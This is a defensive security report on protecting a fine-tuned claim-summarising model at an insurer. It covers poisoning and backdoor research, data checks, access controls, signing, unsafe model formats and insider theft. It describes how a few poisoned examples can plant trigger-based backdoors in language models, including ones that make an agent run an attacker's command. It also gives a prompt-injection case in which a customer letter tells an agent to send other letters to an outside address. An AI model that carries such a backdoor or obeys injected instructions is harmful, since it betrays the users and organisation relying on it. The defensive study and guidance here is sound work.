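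The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the first method could poison 0.01% of a set of 400 million captioned images, or 40,000 images, for about $60. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues later showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that attackers could also plant text in public comment sections. They built a method for estimating how much of that text would remain after developers collected and filtered the pages.

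A small number of bad records can compromise a model even when the dataset is large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. A model that learned the connection would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

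The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

The insurer is fine-tuning a model, not training one from scratch, so the same researchers' fine-tuning tests are more relevant. In one, they taught an 8-billion-parameter model, the same size as the insurer's, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference. In another, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

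Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the German test. It gives the success rate as (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. Raising *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the *β* needed for any given success rate by only about five. But the formula underestimates *β* itself, predicting 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples when the actual tests needed 50 to 90.

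*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes an explanation based on a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. In this model, if the share of poisoned data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger to compensate when the neuron can't learn new features, but only 10 times stronger when it can. Real language models are far more complicated, so this mechanism is only a plausible explanation for them.

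### Why the number varies

Later experiments needed many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden use of outside tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the behaviour reliably, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the earlier tests, the share of poisoned data didn't predict success. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier tests, so this is a weaker test of whether adding clean data makes poisoning less effective.

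*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder attack still, which aimed to make a model run an attacker's command on a user's computer and keep doing so after several rounds of clean training. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study that found 250 documents to be enough, but here all five runs with 250 documents failed completely. With 2,500 documents, one 4-billion-parameter model gave the command on 1.4% of test prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the rate was 10.5% for one kind of trigger and 92.7% for another.

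One comparison in that study looks like dilution, though chance could account for much of the gap. With 50,000 documents, the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts for a smaller model trained on less clean text, and on 0.8% for a larger model trained on more. Each figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated the larger model's training three times with 0.1% poison, the rate for the same kind of trigger varied from 3.8% to 20%.

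These results don't tell the insurer exactly how many falsified summaries would plant a backdoor in its model. The repair firm's bribed annotator falsified 40, which is far fewer than 750 and slightly fewer than the 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5 needed, although 20 were enough when the researchers made the model learn faster from each example. Each annotator handles about 167 summaries, so one dishonest annotator could plant enough for the easier kind of backdoor, while reaching 750 would take five. The insurer should plan for the lower number because its attacker wants the model to add a stock phrase when it sees a company's name, which is probably closer to switching language than to operating a computer.

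The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly's team reported that clean data hardly helps when it is mixed in with the poison. It can help if the model trains on it afterwards. In one test, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples. In another, 100 examples that corrected the exact misbehaviour cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the insurer has only 20,000 examples, and it can't write corrections for a backdoor it doesn't know about.

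Adding clean data does help with ordinary mistakes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted training data grew. The loss roughly followed *Cε^a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its training. If tired annotators make random slips in 2% of summaries, the insurer can reduce the damage by adding good ones, but it can't count on that against the repair firm.

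### Searching for bad records

Filters that look for unusual records have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such filters and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because the examples read like normal, relevant training data. "Damage confirmed by inspection" would look just as normal in a claim summary. The agencies also recommend this kind of anomaly detection, and it may still catch crude attacks and broken files. But it can also remove the rare claims, such as those for gas explosions, that the model most needs to learn from.

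Newer filters may do better. On 19 poisoned sets of captioned images, *TraceGuard* (2026) caught an average of 98.4% of the bad records, while three older filters caught between 7% and 47%. It also rejected 5.4% of the good records. The insurer should not expect the same performance on letters. Even at these rates, a filter checking 20,000 summaries, 40 of them false, would flag about 1,117, of which only 39 would be false. The insurer would want a claims handler to read those 1,117 before deleting any.

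A filter also has to catch almost every planted example to stop a determined attacker. If it catches 90% of 1,000 planted examples, the remaining 100 are still more than GPT-3.5 needed. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training data before use to remove hidden triggers. This wouldn't reliably help the insurer, because the repair firm's trigger is its own name, and a faithful rewrite would keep both the name and the false claim.

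People can also read a random sample. The table shows the chance that a sample contains at least one bad record.

| Bad records | Sample size | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 of 400,000 letters | 1,000 | 46% |
| 250 of 400,000 letters | 4,800 | 95% |
| 40 of 20,000 summaries | 200 | 33% |
| 40 of 20,000 summaries | 1,440 | 95% |
| 1,000 of 20,000 summaries | 200 | Over 99.9% |

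The claims handler's sample of 200 summaries would almost certainly expose the "liability accepted" mistake if it occurred in one summary in 20, as in the last row, but would probably include none of the bribed annotator's false summaries. The claims handler would have to read 1,440 summaries to have a 95% chance of including one of them, which would take 120 hours at five minutes each.

She must also recognise the bad letters she reads. If she spots only half of those in the first row, her chance of finding any falls from 46% to 27%, and she would need to read about 9,500 letters to raise it to 95%. Even if she reads 1,000 of the 400,000 letters and finds nothing wrong, there could still easily be 1,200 bad ones.

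The insurer can do better by checking every summary for a few dangerous statements. A program could list every summary in which the insurer has accepted liability, confirmed damage or agreed a payment, then use the random references to look up each claim. If a summary includes an inspection that confirmed the damage but the claim file contains no inspection, a person investigates. This would catch all 40 false summaries, provided somebody had thought to include inspections and the claim files were accurate. The random sample is still useful for mistakes that nobody has thought of.

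Finding bad records before training is worthwhile because later remedies are uncertain. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite*, nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor effectively from a deployed model. That is a little too pessimistic, since corrective training worked on GPT-3.5, but those researchers knew exactly what they had planted.

### What a signature proves

After engineers check a dataset, they need to know that nobody changes it before training. A hash will reveal a change, but an intruder who can edit the dataset may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. An engineer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The intruder would then have to steal the secret key as well to hide a change.

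The agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the new version. They also recommend a provenance record that people can add to but not delete from. A training program should check the dataset against this record every time it starts. If the check fails, the program should stop and the engineers should look for the change. At the insurer, the first entry would record the 20,000 letters as they left the archive, the second the letters without identifiers, and the third the letters with their summaries. The insurer should store the letters elsewhere and put only their hashes in the record, so that it can still delete a customer's letter when it has to.

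As with the downloaded model's fingerprint, none of this shows that the data was sound to begin with. If the vendor signs a file that contains the 40 false summaries, the signature will still be valid. For web data, a hash will reveal a change made by somebody who buys an expired address and replaces the picture there, but not a picture that was already malicious when the dataset's creators recorded the hash. The insurer's engineers should therefore add their own signature only after the claims handler has finished, and record what she checked, such as "1,440 summaries read, two corrected". The implementation team will later need signatures on the model's weights for the same reason, with the same limit.

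The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material, and the insurer could require this in the vendor's contract. But an honest vendor could sign without knowing about the bribe. The provenance record is more useful here, if it shows which annotator wrote each summary. When a claims handler finds one false summary, the engineers can then pull all 167 by that annotator and check them that afternoon.

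### Cleaning logs before reuse

Logs from the live summariser need all four kinds of cleaning again. They contain full letters, including the names and account numbers that the engineers removed from the vendor's copies. Error messages in the logs may include the keys that programs use to connect to each other. Customers and staff can also put false text into the logs. Uncorrected summaries may carry the model's mistakes into the next training set, as the repair firm's phrase did.

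If staff handle 1,000 letters a day, the logs will contain about 250,000 summaries after a year. A few thousand would be enough to keep the model up to date, so the insurer can limit training to summaries that a claims handler has checked against the claim file.

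## Controlling access in modelling and science teams

The insurer's 12 scientists would like to open any letter, install any package and start any training job without asking. Under least privilege, each would have only the access their current task needs. This conflicts with what the scientists want because research tasks change during the work, so nobody can list in advance everything a task will need.

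### The researchers' case

Suppose a scientist notices that the model summarises subsidence claims badly. After searching the letters for an afternoon, she finds that the model fails when a neighbour is claiming too, because it mixes up the two people. It makes the same mistake with burst pipes and fallen trees. If she had needed approval for a list of letters before opening any, she would have asked only for subsidence letters and probably never found the cause.

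Wide access also helps security. People who read many summaries are the most likely to notice an odd phrase in them, and a scientist who sees only scores cannot spot "liability accepted". Overly strict rules also lead people to keep private copies, which nobody monitors. Booth and colleagues describe their practices as a starting point rather than a checklist, and tell organisations to consider cost and feasibility when choosing among them.

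The opposing argument is that anyone who steals a scientist's password can open everything she can. Removing identifiers from the letters reduces the harm only partly, because the software misses some. A scientist may also be dishonest.

However, the researchers' arguments are mostly about reading and experimenting. Hardly any experiment requires permission to edit the live summariser or upload letters to the internet. The insurer can therefore let scientists read widely inside a closed environment, while controlling what enters, what leaves and who can change things that other people rely on. These controls still make some work slower or harder. A scientist who wants to compare the summariser with a commercial model can't just send the commercial model 500 letters, and she may wait a day for a package she could have installed at home in a minute.

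### Who gets access to what

The table applies this to the insurer. The numbers are invented, and the approvers follow the earlier division of responsibility.

| Access | Who gets it | For how long | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw letters | One named scientist with a stated question, on screen only | One working day | Heads of science and data |
| Cleaned letters | All 12 scientists, up to 500 letters a day on screen; training jobs, with no daily limit | Three months, renewable | Head of science |
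| New weights | Scientists can send the model letters and get summaries back; only training, testing and release programs can read the file | While the program runs, or two hours for a person making a repair | Head of science for programs; heads of science and platform for a person |
| Training jobs | Any scientist, on accepted datasets, up to a weekly allowance of computer time | Until the job ends, with a maximum of 24 hours | Nobody within the allowance; head of science above it |
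| Outside network | Nobody directly; packages arrive through the platform team's store, and results leave through an export folder | One transfer at a time | Head of platform for packages; head of data for exports |
| Production | No scientists, though they can see scores and error counts on a separate page | No access | Head of claims, for each release |

Scientists seldom need the raw letters, but one who suspects that the cleaning software has garbled the dates has to compare the raw and cleaned versions. A day's access to the raw letters is enough for that.

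The daily limit of 500 cleaned letters should hardly affect honest work, since a scientist who reads one letter a minute for eight hours gets through 480. A thief with her password would need 800 days to view all 400,000. Training jobs have to read letters much faster, so they get separate credentials, and nobody sees the text on screen.

The expiry date is meant to end access that people forget to revoke. If a scientist moves to another department and nobody tells the platform team, her access still expires after three months.

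The model may also have memorised parts of the letters. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who already have access to that data. The 12 scientists have that access but the outside evaluators don't, so before the evaluators receive a login, the head of data should decide whether they can use the model.

### Separate environments for exploring and building

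Scientists explore in one environment, and the insurer uses a second environment to build the model it will deploy. The exploration environment contains the cleaned letters, notebooks and computers for training, but has no connection to the claims software. When a scientist finds a method that works, she submits a recipe consisting of the code, the settings and the names of the dataset and starting model. A program in the second environment fetches each item from its approved store, checks its fingerprint and trains the model again with nobody logged in. The insurer then deletes the exploration copy of the model.

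Training twice keeps a hidden change on a scientist's machine from spreading beyond it. Colleagues can read a recipe of a few hundred lines, but not 8 billion weights. For the insurer, the second run might cost £100. A laboratory that spends tens of millions of pounds on a training run can't afford to repeat it, so it has to apply the strict controls to the only run, while its researchers are still making decisions about it. This makes the conflict between research and security much harder to avoid at a large laboratory.

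Booth and colleagues give high priority to separating and protecting each development environment. They also recommend keeping weights apart from training data, so that somebody who breaks into one store doesn't get both.

### Credentials that expire with the job

A training job needs a credential to open the letters. The easiest method is for the scientist to paste her own password into the notebook. This gives the job all of her access, and the password remains in the notebook afterwards. A job scheduler, the program that assigns work to the shared computers, can do better:

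1. The scientist submits the job and names the dataset, the version of the code and the starting model.
2. The scheduler checks that she is allowed to use all three.
3. It creates a credential that can read those three items and write to one new folder.
4. The credential lasts an hour. The scheduler renews it while the job is running and stops when the job ends.

If a malicious package gets into the job, as the infected LiteLLM did at Mercor, it can read the 20,000 cleaned letters in the training set but not the rest of the archive. It also cannot send the letters out, because the job has no outside network access. Some people will still paste in passwords, so Booth and colleagues recommend scanning every environment continuously for credentials stored as plain text.

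RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also recommends letting only authorised roles start or modify training. The insurer could give this permission to all 12 scientists but not to the data engineers or the labelling vendor, who never need it.

### Approval by two people

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls access to its model weights. An employee who needs them has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone.

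The choice of second approver also affects the risk. Suppose each of the 12 scientists' accounts has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one is stolen is then about 22%. If any scientist can approve another's request, a thief needs two accounts, and the chance falls to 2.3%. If only the head of platform can approve requests, and his account has the same 2% risk, the thief needs his account and one scientist's, and the chance is about 0.4%. The true figures would be higher because one convincing fake email could fool several people in the same week.

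A second person's approval works less well against insiders. Two dishonest colleagues can approve each other's requests, and a busy manager may approve 40 a day without reading them. The insurer should therefore require it only for a few actions that are rare or hard to undo, such as opening raw letters, copying weights and changing shared training code. If every experiment needed approval, colleagues would soon stop checking what they approved.

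### Running a model without being able to copy it

Most experiments need only the model's answers. A server can load the weights, accept a letter and return a summary. The scientist's account can send requests to the server but has no permission to open the weights file.

Some research needs more than this because the scientist's code has to run beside the weights. For instance, she may want to find out which parts of the model respond to the words "liability accepted". She can submit her code as a job that returns its results through a folder with a size limit. The insurer's model takes up 16 gigabytes, so with a limit of 100 megabytes per job, taking it out in pieces would require 160 jobs, all of which would appear in the log.

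The platform engineers who run the server could still copy the file. RAND recommends processing data in a secure enclave, a part of the computer that uses encryption to keep out other programs and people, which can include the machine's administrators. It also recommends backups that nobody can alter, especially for logs. If the security team controls these backups, a platform engineer can't erase the record of what he copied.

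### How long it takes to copy a model out

A limit on outgoing data gives the security team more time to notice a theft. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the transfer speed. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 trillion bytes, so copying it at 1 megabyte per second takes about 23 days. Smaller files copy faster, so the same limit leaves less time to notice their theft.

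| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| The insurer's 8-billion-parameter model | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 4 gigabytes | 67 minutes |
| 400,000 letters as plain text, at 3 kilobytes each | 1.2 gigabytes | 20 minutes |
| An adapter with 40 million parameters | 80 megabytes | 80 seconds |
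| The 20,000 letters in the training set | 60 megabytes | 1 minute |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that some teams train instead of changing the original model. If the insurer trained one, a thief would need to steal only the adapter, because anybody can download the original.

Anthropic uses this kind of limit, and explains that the large size of its weights gives the defender an advantage. The insurer's model is too small to give it that advantage. A thief who started copying it at 7 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 11:30. To stretch the theft to 23 days, the insurer would have to lower the limit to 8 kilobytes per second, and a scientist would then wait 21 minutes to send out a 10-megabyte report. Even at that speed, a thief could copy the 20,000 letters in about two hours.

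The limit also has to apply to the environment as a whole. If ten machines are each allowed 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controls all ten can take the insurer's model in 27 minutes and the trillion-parameter model in 2.3 days.

For a small model, controlling where data can go is therefore more useful than controlling how fast it travels. The exploration environment should be able to send files only to the export folder, and any attempt to connect elsewhere should alert the security team immediately.

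The insurer's starting model is free, so stolen weights would be valuable mainly for what they had memorised from customers' letters, and a thief who could reach the letters would take those instead. An intruder who replaced the weights could do more damage, for example by making the summariser favour a particular repair firm. The insurer should therefore give write access to the model store at least as much attention as read access.

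### What laboratories have done

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* was an early attempt to list the threats to companies whose weights are their most valuable asset. It described 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations included keeping copies of the weights on a few controlled systems and giving fewer people access.

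Anthropic published its measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Besides the approval system and the limit on outgoing data, which it called preliminary, the company reported that its staff devices ran only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code needed extra reviews and a digital signature. These were among more than 100 new controls. The company thought it might eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection.

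Anthropic promised protection against "basic" insiders, meaning employees with no access to the systems that process weights. It classed anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, as a "sophisticated" insider and excluded them from the standard. Requiring approval by two people would still hinder such an employee, but the company didn't claim that it would stop one. The same definition would exclude every insurance scientist who could request a two-hour repair session. Anthropic's shorter post, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, lists defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things the company wanted to improve.

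All of this is Anthropic's own account, though the company reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the initial design. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as remaining work, which suggests that research and security still conflicted there too.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole confidential documents about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Google had most of the usual controls. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google restricted the documents to employees whose work related to them, logged transfers off its network and compared where people logged in with where they used their door badges.

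Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the documents. Prosecutors alleged that he copied text from them into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023, or about ten a week. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the office door, so the building's records showed him at work.

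In December 2023, Google detected a separate upload. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His lawyers argued that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, The Wire China reported. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his actions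 would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison, Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

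A limit on the speed of outgoing data would not have helped here. If each file was 1 megabyte, all 500 could have left in just over eight minutes. Need-to-know access didn't help either, because Ding's job required access to the files. A control on destinations would have been more relevant, but a rule that blocked only other companies' storage sites would have missed his personal account, which was on Google's own cloud service. The rule has to name the accounts that may receive files, as the insurer's export folder does.

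Google's logs contained the evidence of the theft all along. If the insurer catches someone making one forbidden upload, the security team should search that person's whole history the same day, whatever explanation they give. The theft went on for almost a year, even though it didn't take much skill. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

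### The intern accused of sabotage

An insider can also do damage without taking anything. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company alleges in the suit that he tampered with the code of an internal training project in June and July of that year because he was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the alleged target as the company's infrastructure for training language models. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's narrower claim that he disrupted one research project but no official projects or other business.

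If the narrower account is right, keeping research separate from production may have limited the damage, although the intern might just have had no interest in the official projects. Separation wouldn't have protected his colleagues, who would have shared the exploration environment with him. The useful control for them is to require approval for changes to shared code. At the insurer, a scientist can edit her own copy of the training code freely, but a colleague must approve any change to the version everyone uses. Interns would follow the same rule.

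Sabotage can go unnoticed for weeks because failed experiments are normal. If a colleague's training job keeps crashing in the shared environment, he will probably blame his own code. He can test this by running the same recipe in the production training environment. If it works there, somebody should check what has changed in the shared environment. Named accounts and signed changes would then show who made each edit.

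The alleged motive suggests an easier precaution. The insurer could publish each scientist's weekly allowance of computer time, so that scientists would at least know whether a colleague is getting more.

### AI agents as users

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it. Agents can do much of a scientist's routine work, and they need access to do it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in April 2026, argues that traditional frameworks were never designed for the security problems of agents. The basic rules for human users still apply to agents, beginning with a separate account for each one.

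Suppose a scientist asks an agent to find out why the model confuses neighbours. If the agent uses her login, the log will show that she opened 400 letters at three in the morning, and nobody will be able to tell whether the agent, the scientist or a thief opened them. If she has permission to view raw letters that day, the agent does too. If the agent has its own account, its permissions can be limited to reading the cleaned letters. The log then records both the agent and the scientist who started it, and the account closes when the task ends. An agent should never have more access than the person who started it or be able to pass its access on to another agent.

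Agents work much faster than people, so an agent could use up the daily limit of 500 letters in a minute. The insurer would have to set a separate limit for each task and leave bulk reading to jobs that return only counts or scores. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. If a customer's letter contained an instruction to send other letters to an outside address, an agent that read it might follow it, whereas a scientist would just think the letter was odd. Agents that read letters should therefore have no access to the outside network, even if the scientist who started them has it.

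Two-person approval also needs to count an agent and the scientist who started it as one person. Otherwise, she could have her own agent approve her requests. Booth and colleagues suggest checking that no model can make significant security decisions without a human involved. Anthropic's practice in 2025 was roughly consistent with this. The company used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up second reviews of small updates to changes that people had already approved.

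The number of requests may be the hardest part. If each of the 12 scientists runs five agents and each agent requests extra access ten times a day, somebody has to answer 600 requests a day, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. The insurer would have to give agents a fixed set of permissions for each kind of task and refuse everything else automatically. A scientist whose agent is refused can then decide whether to request the extra access in her own name.

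## Handing the model to implementation teams

When training ends, the eight implementation engineers receive a 16-gigabyte file of weights and a report of scores. Neither shows which summaries the model was trained on, where it fails or which uses the scientists consider safe. The engineer who sent "liability accepted" letters to the payment queue made a reasonable guess from the information available.

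### What should travel with the model

| Item | What it includes at the insurer | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Weights, settings and the chat template, a short program that arranges instructions and letters in the layout the model expects | Engineers borrow another model's template, and the summaries get worse for no obvious reason |
| Code | The training recipe and any code needed to load the model | Nobody can rebuild the model after the scientist who trained it leaves |
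| Lineage | The starting model, the dataset version and the vendor's batches in it | The insurer discovers a bribed annotator but can't tell whether the live model learned from his work |
| Known weaknesses | The model repeats customers' claims as fact and confuses neighbours who both claim | An engineer builds a payment rule on "liability accepted" |
| Test results | Scores for each type of claim, and a description of the test letters | A good average hides poor summaries of handwritten letters |
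| Conditions of use | A claims handler reads each summary with the letter open; the starting model's licence | Another department uses the summaries to set premiums |

ETSI expects developers to give operators much of this, including the sources of the training data, the model's limitations and how it might fail. Developers must also tell operators about any security threat they couldn't resolve. The scientists may see a model's tendency to repeat customers' claims as fact as a quality problem and leave it out of a security document. The handover form should therefore include a question about what the model gets wrong, without using the word "security".

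The package should not include real letters, because ETSI's standard allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. The scientists could instead write 50 fictional letters for the engineers to test with, including one from a customer who wrongly believes the insurer has accepted liability. The engineers should also keep the previous model and its package, because ETSI wants operators to be able to restore a version known to work.

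Models on public sites usually come with much less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the largest such site. Only 7.1% named a training dataset, and 29.6% named the model they were based on. Well-known models may be better documented than these figures suggest, since only 7.7% of the models had even one "like" and many are probably experiments that nobody else uses. Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's history from the model itself, such as statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). But it's much easier for the insurer's scientists to write down the history while they still remember it.

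### Model files that can run code

Some model files can run a program as soon as somebody opens them. The best-known format that allows this is pickle, which is built into the Python programming language. A pickle file stores instructions that Python follows to rebuild the model, and these can call almost any function on the computer. Normally those functions build tables of numbers, but in a malicious file they might copy passwords or delete files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight methods of saving a model that have this weakness, including pickle.

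Safer formats such as Safetensors hold only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions for the computer to follow, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (model folders) created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) reported that downloads of pickle models were still rising, and that developers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle copy beside it.

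The insurer could ban pickle files. Based on figures from Qin and colleagues, the ban would affect fewer than one in ten popular new repositories, and some of those would also offer a safe copy. If a scientist badly needs a model that comes only as a pickle file, the platform team can open it on an isolated computer that holds no credentials, save the weights as Safetensors and delete the original.

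The alternative is to scan pickle files before opening them, but scanners often raise false alarms or give inconclusive results. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of about 700 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' tests. At that rate, an engineer who checks 40 harmless models a year would get about ten false alarms and might well stop taking them seriously.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on artificial files grouped into 135 families, 70 known to be malicious and 65 known to be harmless. The first, ModelScan, was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 families. It failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious families. If the insurer's download program blocked files only when ModelScan flagged them, it would let in all 48, so the program has to treat an unfinished scan as a failure. The second scanner,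 ModelAudit, caught all 70 malicious families but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. The third, Fickling, flagged every harmless family it judged.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner did far better, catching all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagging only 0.7% of the harmless ones. However, they built both the scanner and the test set, so the result needs an independent check.

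Even a perfect scanner for model files would miss code stored elsewhere in the repository. Some models need their own loading code, which arrives as ordinary program files and runs if the user switches on an option to trust it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. When they ran several model scanners on the repositories they collected, the scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mostly examine the model files. Tools for ordinary program code found weaknesses, though mostly minor ones. The insurer can avoid the problem by choosing a model that standard software can load. Otherwise, someone has to read the code and approve it like any other dependency.

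The chat template is also a program, even when it comes in the same file as safely stored weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) showed that altering only the template can change how a model behaves, and that the altered files passed Hugging Face's automated scans. The engineers should compare the template with the original developer's copy, particularly if they downloaded a compressed version that a stranger uploaded.

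### Signing a model and checking the signature

Once the scientists have assembled the package, a signature lets the engineers confirm that nobody has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. At the insurer, it would work like this:

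1. When training ends, a signing program computes a hash of every file in the package, including the template and the handover form.
2. It writes the hashes in a list and signs the list with a secret key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself stays the same.
3. Before loading the model, the engineers' release program checks that the signer is on the insurer's list of approved signers.
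4. It confirms that the signature matches the list of hashes.
5. It computes the hash of each file again and compares it with the list. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or extra, the program stops.

The third step is easy to forget. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, and the signature will be valid. The release program therefore has to check that the signature comes from the expected signer. Under IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models, for example, the user specifies the IBM identity that should have signed them.

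CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. It also recommends checking the signature immediately after download and again just before loading. The second check would detect weights that an intruder had replaced in the insurer's model store.

The signature should cover the whole package. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) explains that organisations commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, which leaves templates and other supporting files open to tampering. If the insurer signed only its weights, an intruder could alter the template and the signature check would still pass.

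Any change to the model also requires a new signature. Suppose the engineers compress the weights to a quarter of their size to run the model on cheaper computers. Every hash of the weights changes, so the scientists' signature no longer matches. The engineers should sign the compressed copy themselves and record which model it came from. They should also repeat the tests, because the scientists' scores came from the uncompressed model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that hashing and signing recur throughout a model's life, since each transformation requires both again.

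If the insurer keeps one secret signing key for years, anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the insurer's name. CoSAI describes a newer practice in which the signer receives a short-lived certificate. The signature can still be checked after the certificate expires, according to *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a post from Sigstore, the project that provides this service.

Buyers can't yet count on a model being signed. NVIDIA says it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and that this made it the first major model site to offer signatures. If a model is unsigned, the insurer can only record the hash of the copy it tested and refuse to load anything else.

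As with a dataset, a valid signature does not prove that the model is safe or accurate. CoSAI distinguishes signed claims that a file is unchanged, claims about how a model was made, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. A signature on a score of 92% shows only that the science team reported that score and that nobody has edited it since. The score can still come from a bad test, such as the insurer's, which rewarded the model for writing "liability accepted".

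### Controlling outside software

The summariser also relies on several hundred pieces of outside software. A malicious update to any one of them could read everything the application can, as the LiteLLM compromise did at Mercor. Four controls reduce the risk.

The engineers can pin every dependency, including indirect ones, by version and hash. They can also install only from a private mirror, the platform team's store of approved copies. If new releases wait, say, seven days before entering the mirror, others have time to notice a problem. PyPI removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out.

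The fourth control protects the software that the insurer publishes internally. The insurer's build system, which assembles the application from its parts, should not hold a publishing credential that lasts for months. For each build, the mirror can instead issue a credential that works only for that application and expires after ten minutes. The publishing step should also run separately from scanners and other outside tools, because a malicious scanner could otherwise use the credential before it expires.

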